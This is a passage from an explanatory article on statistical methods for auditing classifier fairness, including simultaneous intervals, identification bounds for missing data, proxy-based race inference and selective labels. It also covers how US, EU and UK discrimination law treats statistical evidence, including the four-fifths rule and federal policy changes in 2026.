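Repeating the cross-validation 10,000 times on 1,000 German credit records made it possible to check this version against something close to the truth. In one published comparison, the first model was both more accurate than the second (71% against 61%) and fairer (a gap of 11 points against 15). Across the 10,000 repetitions, the first model was better only 46% of the time. The Bayesian method, applied to the published split alone, gave a 78% probability that the first model was better. That estimate usefully showed that the result was uncertain, but it was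 still too high.

### Many groups at once

If an auditor computes a separate 95% interval for each of 58 groups, about three intervals will miss the true value on average. Simultaneous intervals are wider, so that in 95% of samples all of them contain their true values. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk of a miss by the number of groups. With 58 groups, each interval extends 3.33 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, which makes it 70% wider.

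This is more cautious than necessary when groups overlap. Black men under 25 are also counted among Black men, so an unusual sample tends to affect both estimates together. Cherian and Candès (2024), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use the bootstrap to account for this:

1. Resample the whole test sample.
2. For each group, compute how far the resampled disparity is from the original estimate, and divide by approximately its standard error.
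3. Record the largest of these scaled errors.
4. Repeat many times, and use the 95th percentile of the recorded errors in place of 1.96 for every group.

Without the scaling in step 2, the smallest groups would produce nearly all the largest errors, and every group would get an interval wide enough for the smallest. For very small groups, Cherian and Candès replace the standard error with a more stable quantity, which keeps the method reliable but makes those groups' intervals wider.

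They prove that the intervals have the stated reliability in large samples. In one simulation with smaller samples, bounds designed to hold 90% of the time held 81% of the time with 200 observations and 88% with 1,600.

They applied their methods to ProPublica's COMPAS data on 6,781 people. Combining race, sex and age gave 58 groups, although the paper later gives the number as 48. The audit looked for groups whose false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but were rated high-risk, was more than 5 points above the average. It flagged younger Black defendants and nearly every group of defendants under 25. The familiar comparison by race alone would not have shown this pattern by age.

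A second audit measured the share of people rated high-risk who reoffended, the measure COMPAS's developer preferred. It flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25 because their share was more than 5 percentage points below the average. The share for Black defendants was at least 1.9 points higher than for white defendants, with 90% confidence. This supports the developer's claim that a high-risk rating was no less accurate for Black defendants.

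### Flagging and certifying

An auditor flags a group when the data refute the assumption that its disparity is within the tolerance, and certifies it when the data refute the assumption that the disparity exceeds the tolerance. Many groups will be neither flagged nor certified. For example, if a comparison of 400 people with 50 gives an interval from −2 to 26 points and the tolerance is 10 points, the auditor can do neither, because the interval includes disparities both within the tolerance and above it.

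Cherian and Candès also accept different risks of error for the two tasks. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate. For flags, they limit the average share that are false, using the same Benjamini–Hochberg correction as the pymetrics study. In the first COMPAS audit the limit was 10%. At that limit, about two of 20 flags may be false, and the audit does not show which.

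Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, propose a method that needs neither resampling nor a formula for the standard error. An ordinary estimate gives each of the n records a weight of 1/n. To judge whether the true gap could be 5 points, the method looks for the weights closest to equal that would make the weighted gap exactly 5. It then computes

T = −2 × [ log(n × w₁) + log(n × w₂) + … + log(n × wₙ) ]

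where w₁ to wₙ are the new weights. T is zero if all the weights are equal, and it grows as they move apart. For a single group, the 95% confidence interval contains every gap for which T is at most 3.84. The interval does not have to be symmetrical around the estimate.

In simulations with 2, 5 or 10 groups, the 95% confidence regions from Tang and colleagues' method contained the true disparities between 93.7% and 95.5% of the time, compared with 89.4% to 93.3% for the bootstrap. With ten groups and 4,000 observations, a simplified version of the method took about 2 seconds, while the bootstrap took 50 minutes. But the comparison used the unscaled form of Cherian and Candès's bootstrap, which is not the form recommended for small groups. Each simulated group in the coverage test also had about 200 or more members, so the results provide little evidence about the smallest groups.

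A more serious problem is that the interval for COMPAS appears to treat the white defendants' reoffending rate as known exactly. Tang and colleagues estimate, with 95% confidence, that the share of high-risk defendants who reoffended was 1.8 to 5.8 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. Among defendants rated high-risk in ProPublica's published counts, 63% of 2,174 Black defendants and 59% of 854 white defendants reoffended. The standard formula, which allows for sampling error in both rates, gives an interval from about 0 to 8 points.

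Tang and colleagues also use "certify" in a weaker sense, issuing a certificate of fairness whenever the data fail to show a disparity. A classifier tested on the sample of 400 and 50 people would receive a certificate because the interval includes zero, even though a true gap of 26 points is also compatible with the data. A firm could improve its chance of passing by testing fewer people.

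## Bounds for missing data and unknown populations

Confidence and credible intervals narrow as the test sample grows, but some uncertainty stays the same however many cases an auditor collects. This happens when the records omit some people's group, when outcomes are known only for people who were accepted, or when the classifier will be used on an untested population.

### Missing group labels

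Suppose a lender approved 300 of the 500 applicants in group A and 150 of the 300 in group B. Another 200 applicants, who each belong to A or B, did not state their group, and the lender approved 120 of them. The gap, measured as A's approval rate minus B's, is largest if all the approved applicants in this unlabelled set belong to A and all the rejected ones belong to B. It is smallest if the approved ones belong to B and the rejected ones to A.

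| Assumption about the 200 unlabelled people | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 300 of 500 (60.0%) | 150 of 300 (50.0%) | +10.0 points |
| Approvals in A, rejections in B | 420 of 620 (67.7%) | 150 of 380 (39.5%) | +28.3 points |
| Approvals in B, rejections in A | 300 of 580 (51.7%) | 270 of 420 (64.3%) | −12.6 points |

The true gap for these 1,000 applicants therefore lies between about −13 and +28 percentage points. These limits are identification bounds, the smallest and largest values compatible with the incomplete data. Group B's approval rate is between 0.58 and 1.24 times group A's. A regulator applying the four-fifths rule could therefore find adverse impact against B or no adverse impact at all. The regulator could not find adverse impact against A, because A's rate is just above four-fifths of B's even in the case least favourable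 to A.

If the applicants are a random sample from a larger population, each bound also has a sampling error. Adding 1.96 standard errors at each end widens the range to −19 to +34. With ten times as many applicants in the same proportions, the range would be −14 to +30. More data of this kind would not narrow it beyond −13 to +28.

Auditors who leave out unlabelled people usually assume that those people resemble the labelled people in their own group. In this example, the lender would then have approved 60% of the unlabelled people in A and 50% of those in B. But it approved 60% of all 200 unlabelled people, so, barring chance variation, the assumption can hold only if they all belong to A.

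Other information can narrow the bounds. If the lender learned that 100 of the 200 belong to each group, without learning which ones, the gap would lie between −9 and +24 points.

### Inferring race from names and addresses

Sometimes a dataset doesn't record anyone's group. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, explain that US lenders could collect applicants' race for mortgages, but at that time could not do so for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Auditors instead estimate race from proxies, which are recorded facts that correlate with it.

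The best-known method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), uses census data to estimate the probability that a person with a given surname and address belongs to each racial group. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in an analysis that led to a 2013 settlement of $98 million with Ally Bank over car loans.

An invented example with addresses alone shows the problem. A lender has 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods:

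- In North, 90 applicants belong to group a and 10 to group b, and the lender approves 70 people.
- In South, 10 applicants belong to group a and 90 to group b, and the lender approves 40 people.

An auditor who assigns everyone to the most likely group for their neighbourhood compares approval rates of 70% and 40% and reports a gap of 30 points. A second method counts each person partly in both groups, in proportion to the probability that they belong to each. Group a's estimated approval rate is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 40% = 67%, group b's is 43%, and the gap is 24 points.

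The second method is correct if the lender treats the two groups alike within each neighbourhood. The first method then overstates the gap. Two earlier studies of mortgage data, cited by Kallus and colleagues, found that using inferred race tends to have this effect. But an auditor might be looking for unequal treatment within neighbourhoods, which the second method assumes does not exist. If the lender also favours group a among neighbours, the true gap exceeds 24 points.

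Without that assumption, the data give only bounds. If s is the share of a neighbourhood's applicants who are approved and g is the share who belong to group b, the share who are both lies between

max(0, s + g − 1) and min(s, g)

In South, s = 0.4 and g = 0.9, so between 30 and 40 people in group b were approved. In North, between 0 and 10 were. Group b's overall approval rate is therefore between 30% and 50%. The lender approved 110 people in total, so group a's rate is between 60% and 80%, and the gap is between 10 and 50 percentage points. The range is wide, but group b has the lower approval rate throughout it.

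Kallus and colleagues prove that proxies generally cannot determine the exact gap, even with unlimited data. Proxies can do so only if they perfectly predict the group or the decision, or if the auditor adds an assumption such as equal treatment within neighbourhoods. The bounds also depend on the census proportions matching those among applicants. If group b makes up 90% of South's residents but only 70% of its applicants, the calculation uses the wrong value of g.

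They tested their bounds on 14,903 US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. The data did not include surnames, so they used the applicant's county, income or both as proxies for race. The bounds always contained the true gap in approval rates between one racial group and the rest, but they were wide and never ruled out a gap of zero. Sampling error was small, so a larger sample would not have narrowed the bounds much. Adding income to county barely narrowed them either.

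A second test, with better proxies, gave clearer results. It used data on 4,891 patients and a model that recommends high or low doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Two genes that affect the right dose also correlate with race. With these genes as proxies, the bounds showed that, among patients who needed a high dose, the model recommended one less often for Asian patients than for others. Adding the patients' current medicines to the proxies also showed that it did so more often for Black patients than for the rest. The direction of the gap between white and Black patients remained unclear.

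### Bounds from separate data sets

A bank may know its applicants' savings and occupations, while a public census records occupation and ethnicity. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, combine such data sets through the variable they share. For three variables with two values each, the method works as follows:

1. List the eight possible combinations of savings, occupation and ethnicity. Their probabilities are unknown, but they have to agree with both data sets.
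2. These constraints leave two probabilities free. Try 100 values of each, and keep every combination in which all eight probabilities are valid.
3. Apply the bank's classifier to each of these possible populations and compute the gap and the impact ratio.
4. Report the smallest and largest results.

This search quickly becomes impractical. With five variables, it can require checking 10³⁶ combinations. Kallus and colleagues use linear programming, which can find the largest and smallest gaps without checking each one.

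In one test, Ramineni and colleagues used US census data to predict high incomes from capital gains and marital status. Sex appeared only in a separate data set that also recorded marital status. Every impact ratio compatible with the two data sets was below 0.8, which shows that the classifier would fail the four-fifths rule even though no individual's sex was linked to a decision. This was a simple classifier built for research, but the same calculation could justify an inquiry into one in actual use.

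Such clear results may be uncommon. In 25,000 simulated audits, the bounds always contained the true gap, but their average width was 57 percentage points. Ramineni and colleagues suggest using the average of all the compatible gaps as an estimate, because its error was close to zero on average. However, the errors had a standard deviation of 15 points. They cancelled out across the simulations, but a regulator with a single case could still get an estimate that is far from the true gap.

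They also tried two methods that each assume a particular relationship between the variables and produce a single estimate. Both methods estimated the impact ratio to within about 0.001 on the COMPAS data, but were wrong by about 0.18 or more on German credit data. An auditor with only the incomplete data could not have known whether the estimates were accurate.

### Outcomes known only for accepted applicants

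A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. This is the selective labels problem, and it affects equal opportunity, which compares approval rates among people who would repay. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, describe two common responses. One is to test the classifier only on past borrowers, which they warn can be highly misleading about fairness. The other is reject inference, which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants.

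Suppose a lender wants to replace its old classifier with a new one and has 1,000 past applicants from each of two groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Received loans | 800 | 600 |
| New classifier approves | 640, of whom 576 repaid | 480, of whom 432 repaid |
| New classifier rejects | 160, of whom 64 repaid | 120, of whom 48 repaid |
| Did not receive loans | 200 | 400 |
| New classifier approves | 50 | 100 |
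| New classifier rejects | 150 | 300 |

Among past borrowers who repaid, the new classifier approves 90% of each group (576 of 640 in group A and 432 of 480 in group B), so it appears to satisfy equal opportunity exactly. But it would reject 300 people in group B who never had the chance to repay, twice as many as in group A.

If all 300 would have repaid, and none of the 100 it approves would have, group B's true positive rate would be 432/(480 + 300) = 55%. In the opposite case it would be (432 + 100)/(480 + 100) = 92%. The same calculation gives 73% to 91% for group A. The gap therefore depends on what the auditor assumes about the applicants who didn't receive loans. In the next table, they are similar to borrowers for whom the new classifier makes the same decision:

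| Assumption about rejected applicants | Gap in true positive rates, A minus B |
|---|---|
| Left out of the test | 0 |
| None | −19 to +35 points |
| They would repay no more often than similar borrowers | −9 to +19 points |
| They would repay at most 20 percentage points less often than similar borrowers, and never more often | +0.3 to +12 points |
| They would repay as often as similar borrowers | +8 points |

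Coston and colleagues use a more detailed version of the last assumption. They assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would have the same outcomes whether or not they were accepted. The assumption lets them estimate the missing outcomes, but it fails if loan officers relied on something outside the data that predicts repayment, such as an impression from an interview.

The fourth row of the table allows for such an unrecorded factor but limits its effect. This is a simple form of causal sensitivity analysis, which estimates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to change a conclusion. Here, group B remains at a disadvantage if the factor lowers repayment by up to about 20 percentage points. If it could lower repayment by much more, the range would include zero.

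### Lower bounds from population statistics

An outside auditor may have no individual records at all. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, show that totals for each group can still prove that a classifier violates equalized odds. In one of their examples, a region called Left has 30% true positives and the classifier predicts 50%. In a region called Right, both figures are 70%. Equalized odds requires the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) in both regions, so

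0.3 × TPR + 0.7 × FPR = 0.5

0.7 × TPR + 0.3 × FPR = 0.7

The only solution is a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 35%, so the classifier could be fair, but only if it is wrong about 25% of people. If there is also a third region where half the people are actually positive, a fair classifier would have to predict 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 35% = 60% positives there. If the published share of positive predictions is 40%, the classifier cannot satisfy equalized odds.

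Sabato and Yom-Tov measure a violation as the share of people whom the classifier treats differently from a common baseline, and choose the baseline that makes this share smallest. If the baseline false positive rate is 20% and a region's is 10%, half of the region's actual negatives count as treated differently, because the region's rate could come from applying the baseline rate to half of them and never flagging the other half. Since the measure is a share of people rather than a gap between two rates, a regulator cannot compare it with a tolerance for a gap of, say, 10 points.

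They applied the method to classifiers that identified people with cancer from their Bing searches. The classifiers looked for phrases such as "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by the name of a cancer. They compared the share of users identified in each US state in the first half of 2019 with official cancer rates. The number of people treated differently from the baseline must have been at least 35% of the number of true cases for stomach cancer, and at least 12% for breast cancer.

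These figures assume that cancer is as common among a state's Bing users as in the official statistics. If Bing users in some states are younger than the state's population, for example, part of the apparent unfairness could come from that age difference.

A lower bound can show that a classifier is unfair but not that it is fair, because the true unfairness may be much higher. Across more than 800 classifiers built from 1990 US census data, with states as the groups, the median bound was 48% of the true value for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees. The bounds can be even less informative with only two groups, since two equations with two unknowns usually have a solution. For a model trained on COMPAS data, the lower bound was 3.34% and the true value was 10.44%. *Fairness and Unfairness in Binary and Multiclass Classification* (Sabato, Treister and Yom-Tov, 2022) extends the approach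 to classifiers with more than two possible decisions.

### Worst cases over future populations

Even complete records cover only people who have already applied. Future applicants may differ, so an auditor can compute the largest fairness gap across all populations within a stated distance of the test data.

One common distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two populations give to any event. A distance of 5% means that replacing 5% of the people in one population could produce the other. Selection by the classifier is one such event, so a group's selection rate can change by at most 5 percentage points. If the allowed distances for groups A and B are d_A and d_B, the future gap lies within

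measured gap ± (d_A + d_B)

provided that neither selection rate reaches 0% or 100%. With selection rates of 60% and 50% and a distance of 5% for each group, the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 20 points.

True positive rates can change much more, because they depend on fewer people. If 20 of a group's 100 applicants are qualified and the classifier selects 16 of them, the true positive rate is 80%. Replacing five of those 16 people (5% of the group) with qualified people whom the classifier rejects lowers the rate by 25 points, to 55% (11 out of 20).

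The distance is an assumption about the future that an auditor cannot confirm from the test sample, though past changes offer some guidance. When Black and colleagues moved a mortgage model from Suffolk County to a more rural area, its gap rose by 22 points. Apart from sampling error, the distances for the two groups must have totaled at least 22%. An auditor who had allowed 5% for each group would have given false reassurance.

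A single distance also limits how many applicants may change but not how they change, so the worst case may be unrealistic. The earlier hiring classifier selects 80% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without. If the share with experience may change by up to 10 percentage points in each group, and nothing else changes, each selection rate moves by at most 0.1 × 60 = 6 points and the gap by at most 12. If any 10% of each group could change, the gap could move by up to 20 points. The 12-point limit depends on experience being the only relevant difference between present and future applicants.

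Instead of choosing a distance, an auditor can report the smallest one that could change the verdict. If the measured gap is 10 points and the tolerance is 15, the classifier is sure to stay within the tolerance only if the distance is at most 2.5% for each group. The regulator can then judge whether a change that small is plausible.

### Wide bounds and added assumptions

Bounds computed without assumptions are often too wide to support a decision. In the pymetrics data, about 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups studied. If any of them could be Black, and pymetrics recommended roughly half of them, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from about 6% to 95%.

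The width of the bounds depends mostly on how much data is missing. In the first lending example, if only 20 people had not stated their group and the lender had approved 12 of them, the gap would lie between 7 and 12 points. Kallus and colleagues argue that even very wide bounds are useful because they show when data are too poor to support conclusions. A single estimate from the same data would look more precise only because it depends on an assumption that readers may not notice.

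Added assumptions can narrow the bounds. In the mortgage study, Kallus and colleagues assumed that the relationship between race and approval changes gradually with income. With income as the only proxy, the bounds then showed that white applicants' approval rate was either higher than Black applicants' or about the same, but not how large any difference was.

An auditor could state such an assumption in the lending example with 200 unlabelled people. Suppose 100 of them belong to each group. If the approval rates of the unlabelled people in A and B differ by at most 20 points in either direction, the overall gap is between 3 and 12 points. Group A's overall rate would be higher unless group B's approval rate among the unlabelled people exceeded group A's by at least 36 points. A regulator that considers such a large reversal implausible can conclude that group B has the lower approval rate.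 Otherwise, it can identify this assumption as the point of disagreement with the auditor.

Despite this openness, an auditor can try several assumptions and report only the one that gives the preferred answer. The remedies are the same as for d-hacking: the auditor can register the assumptions before seeing the results, or report the bounds under each of them, as in the table of rejected applicants.

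New data can replace some of these assumptions. The lender could ask a random sample of the 200 people for their group and lend to a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. If everyone in the sample answers, the missing group labels leave only sampling error, which a larger sample reduces. If some people refuse to answer, part of the original problem remains. The random loans will probably cost the lender money.

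## What discrimination law requires of statistical evidence

A gap between groups can start a discrimination case, but a court must also ask what caused the gap and whether the employer can justify it. Courts in the US and Europe consider whether the figures cover enough people and whether chance could explain the gap. Neither the US Supreme Court nor the EU's Court of Justice has set a numerical threshold that decides either question in every case.

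### The three steps of a US disparate impact case

The US doctrine of disparate impact began with Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971. Duke Power, a North Carolina electricity company, required new employees to have a high-school diploma and pass two aptitude tests to work in its better-paid departments. Census figures showed that 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court held that such requirements can be illegal even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, as JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) recounts. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers employment.

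A case has three steps, which Raghavan and Kim describe:

1. The plaintiff shows that an employer's practice disproportionately screens out a protected group. Evidence strong enough to require an answer from the employer is called a prima facie case.
2. The employer can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that would meet the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

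The estimated gap is used in the first step. The second step usually needs different statistics, such as a study showing that people with higher scores do the job better. This evidence must also fit the way the employer uses the scores. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a study that justifies a pass mark may not be enough to justify ranking candidates by score. The third step compares two practices, a problem that Auerbach and colleagues' statistical test addresses. Raghavan and Kim report that very few plaintiffs win at this step.

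Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) shows that a gap in pass rates between groups proves little by itself. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters two promotion exams. The last column of the table shows each gap divided by the standard error it would have if the groups' true pass rates were equal.

| Exam and group | Passed | White candidates who passed | Impact ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
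| Lieutenant, Black candidates | 6 of 19 | 25 of 43 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Lieutenant, Hispanic candidates | 3 of 15 | 25 of 43 | 0.34 | 2.5 |
| Captain, Black candidates | 3 of 8 | 16 of 25 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| Captain, Hispanic candidates | 3 of 8 | 16 of 25 | 0.59 | 1.3 |

The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. White and Hispanic candidates who had done well then sued for intentional discrimination, and the Supreme Court ruled for them by five votes to four. Nobody disputed that the city faced a prima facie case. But the Court held that such a case, "essentially, a threshold showing of a significant statistical disparity", was too little to justify discarding the results because of race. The city needed strong evidence that it would lose at the second or third step.

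The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. A firm therefore runs less legal risk if it looks for gaps between groups before it uses a classifier than if it cancels decisions afterwards.

### The four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978 to explain how they would enforce the law. The rule is only the first sentence of a longer paragraph, section 1607.4(D) of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the rest qualifies it:

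| Evidence | How the agencies may treat it |
|---|---|
| A group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate | They generally regard it as evidence of adverse impact |
| The rate is above four-fifths | They generally do not, but they may if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer discouraged the group from applying |
| The rate is below four-fifths, but the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant | They may find no adverse impact |
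| The rate is below four-fifths, but special recruiting has made a group's applicants atypical | They may find no adverse impact |
| The data indicate adverse impact, but the numbers are too small to be reliable | They may consider results from a longer period, or from similar circumstances elsewhere |
| The employer has not kept the required data | They may infer adverse impact if the employer also has fewer workers from the group than the labour market would suggest |

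Suppose an employer selects 10 of 20 men and 7 of 20 women in one year. The impact ratio is 0.70, but the gap between the selection rates is only about one standard error. If the same rates continue for five years, the employer selects 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women. The ratio is unchanged, but the gap is now 2.1 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. If the women's rate had instead equalled the men's in the other four years, the employer would have selected 47 of 100 women, and the ratio would be 0.94.

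Evidence from elsewhere counts only if the employer used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". This condition is hard to apply to a classifier because a vendor that retrains its model every year, or builds a separate one for each client, may be creating a new procedure each time. Combining results from these models would then hide differences between them, as pooling did in the pymetrics data.

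In the last row of the table, missing data count against the employer, which gives employers a reason to keep records. Identification bounds instead allow for every value the missing data could take.

The guidelines also contain a "bottom line" provision: if the whole selection process for a job has no adverse impact, the agencies usually will not examine its separate stages. An employer could therefore screen applicants with a classifier that has a low impact ratio and offset the disparity in later interviews. But in Connecticut v. Teal (1982), the Supreme Court rejected the bottom line as a defence. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates had passed a state agency's written exam. Although the agency then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, the Court allowed Black candidates who had failed the exam to sue over it.

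### Criticisms of the four-fifths rule

Courts have never adopted the four-fifths rule as the definition of disparate impact. In Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988), a Black bank employee challenged promotions that depended on supervisors' personal judgement, and the Court agreed that disparate impact doctrine covers such decisions. Four justices also declined to set a mathematical formula for statistical evidence. They noted technical criticisms of the four-fifths rule and wrote that it "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". Federal appeals courts have taken the same view. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below 0.8 can be enough for a prima facie case, but often is not when the sample is small, and a ratio above 0.8 does not clear an employer.

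In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins and Chen (2024) trace the rule to guidance from California in 1972. They found no official reason for the figure of 80%. By one account of the meeting where it originated, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%. The rule also spared officials from running significance tests, which they lacked the means to do at the time. Speed still mattered when federal agencies adopted the rule, because the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) faced as many as 80,000 investigations a year.

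Watkins and Chen mainly criticize software that computes the ratio of two selection rates and calls the result "disparate impact". The ratio doesn't show which practice caused the gap or whether the employer can justify it, so a developer who gets 0.85 may be wrong to think that the classifier satisfies the law. The software also uses whatever population is in the developer's data, although courts often dispute that choice. If a fire service hires women to work in Brooklyn, for example, the relevant comparison could be with women in Brooklyn or in all of New York City. Some plaintiffs have lost because they chose too broad a population, but some courts have accepted figures for the general population.

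Raghavan and Kim criticise the rule for comparing selection rates by their ratio instead of their difference. As a result, a very selective employer can fail the rule while a lenient one passes with a disparity that affects far more applicants.

They also point out that a classifier's impact ratio depends on its threshold. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women score above 50, but 30% of men and 10% of women score above 80. A classifier that recommends everyone above 50 has a ratio of 1. If recruiters then interview only the people who score above 80, the ratio for interviews is 0.33, a disparity that a test at the threshold of 50 would miss.

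Raghavan and Kim add that some developers remove inputs and rebuild a model until it passes a statistical test, which may reduce legal risk without removing the cause of the disparity. Employers have adjusted pass marks for the same purpose. In Isabel v. City of Memphis (2005), the city had set the pass mark of a police promotion test at a level that met the four-fifths rule, but a federal appeals court still found a disparate impact.

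These criticisms apply most to vendors that present a ratio above 0.8 as proof of compliance. They matter less for an agency that uses the rule to decide whom to investigate, since an investigation can correct a false alarm. However, when few people are tested, the rule fails to flag many real disparities, which the agency then cannot correct.

### Statistical and practical significance

Raghavan and Kim report that courts use conventional cut-offs of 10%, 5% or 1% for statistical significance, and that only some courts also require practical significance, which means that the difference is large enough to matter. Courts often express statistical significance in standard deviations, by which they mean standard errors. In Castaneda v. Partida (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court noted that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations would make a social scientist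 doubt that it was due to chance.

The two tests can disagree in either direction. In New Haven, Black candidates for captain passed at 0.59 times the white rate, but the gap was only 1.3 standard errors because eight of them took the exam. Now suppose a classifier screens a million applicants from each of two groups and selects 50.0% of one group and 49.8% of the other. The gap is 2.8 standard errors, but the impact ratio is 0.996.

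Jones v. City of Boston (2014) is the leading case on small but statistically significant differences. Boston's police department tested its officers' hair for drugs. Over eight years, about 1.3% of tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, compared with just under 0.3% of tests on white officers and cadets. The plaintiffs denied using cocaine and argued that the test produced false positives for hair types common among Black people.

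About 98.7% of Black officers passed, compared with 99.7% of the other group. The ratio was 0.99, so the department easily satisfied the four-fifths rule. The federal appeals court still found a prima facie case. It held that plaintiffs need not prove practical significance, and wrote that "courts should not treat the rule as generally decisive". The difference would have looked large if the court had compared failures instead of passes, because Black officers tested positive more than four times as often.

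The court relied on the combined results for all eight years, which provide much stronger evidence than a single year when the event is this rare. If the department had tested 500 Black and 1,300 white officers a year, the gap at these rates would be about 1.9 standard errors for one year and about 5.3 for all eight. This calculation somewhat overstates the strength of the evidence, because the department tested many of the same officers repeatedly. Although the court pooled the years, its main legal ruling was about the size of the difference, so Jones is stronger authority against requiring a minimum gap than in favour of pooling years.

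In 2016 the same appeals court accepted that the drug test was job-related and consistent with business necessity, so the statistics did not decide who won. It sent the case back to the lower court for the third step, determining whether the department had refused a less discriminatory alternative, such as following a positive hair test with urine tests.

### Indirect discrimination in EU and UK law

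Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. An employer can justify the practice by showing that it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate and necessary means. Under the directive, national law governs how claimants can use statistics. The word "would" means that a claimant may not need figures if the nature of the rule makes the disadvantage clear.

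When claimants do use statistics, courts rely on questions from Enderby v Frenchay Health Authority (1993). Pamela Enderby, a speech therapist in the British health service, compared her pay with that of pharmacists and clinical psychologists. Speech therapists were almost all women, while the senior grades of the other two professions were mostly men. The EU's Court of Justice left national courts to judge whether the figures covered enough people, whether they reflected chance or short-term events, and whether they were significant overall. If reliable figures show an appreciable difference in pay between two jobs of equal value, one done almost entirely by women and the other mainly by men, the employer must justify the difference.

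The Court applied these questions to a government rule in Seymour-Smith (1999). The UK allowed employees to claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, when the government introduced this requirement, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met it, a ratio of 0.89. The Court said these figures did not appear to show a considerable difference. But it added that a smaller difference could also be evidence of indirect discrimination if it persisted and stayed relatively constant over a long period.

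The persistence of a gap helps to rule out chance but does not make the gap larger, so the Court was accepting that a modest disadvantage can matter if it lasts. When the case returned to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, a majority found a considerable difference because the ratio of men to women who qualified had stayed at about 10 to 9 from 1985 to 1991. The claimants still lost because the Lords decided the government had justified the rule.

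Later UK cases have used significance tests more directly. In Essop v Home Office (2017), civil servants challenged an assessment that they had to pass before promotion. The pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the rate for white candidates, and a report put the probability of such a difference arising by chance at 0.1%. Nobody knew why there was a difference. The UK Supreme Court held that claimants must show that the practice causes a disadvantage but need not explain why. This helps people who challenge a classifier whose workings they cannot inspect. The employer can still show that a particular claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not finishing the assessment.

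### US federal policy in late 2026

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed the EEOC and other federal agencies to give disparate impact claims low priority, according to JURIST. Congress has not changed Title VII, however.

On June 9, 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded that the EEOC's rules on disparate impact were unconstitutional. It proposed three limits on claims:

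- Employers' practices are presumptively job-related, and only irrational or arbitrary ones can lead to liability.
- Plaintiffs must show "robust causality", meaning that the practice itself caused the disparity, not outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- Plaintiffs must have specific evidence of an available alternative that would be equally effective and cause less disparate impact.

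The first limit is hard to reconcile with the statute, which requires the employer to prove job-relatedness and business necessity. According to the Justice Department's summary of the opinion, an employer needs to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helps serve a valid business purpose. The opinion rests on the Office of Legal Counsel's view that disparate impact should serve mainly to "smoke out intentional discrimination" (quoted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*, 2026).

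The robust causality requirement could matter most for classifiers. If a hiring classifier favours experience and more male applicants have it, an employer could argue that an outside factor causes the hiring gap. A plaintiff could reply that the difference in experience affects hiring only because the classifier rewards experience. Griggs supports the plaintiff. Duke Power did not create the gap in high-school diplomas, which the Court linked to segregated schools, but its diploma requirement turned that gap into a gap in jobs.

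Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion is neither a judicial ruling nor legislation and binds only the EEOC, not the courts. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former agency leaders consider it a risk to employers.

Several agencies have nevertheless acted:

- The federal government's personnel office removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring regulations with effect from July 31, 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*.
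- The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July, as reported in ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The EEOC voted in October to rescind its 2012 guidance on job applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

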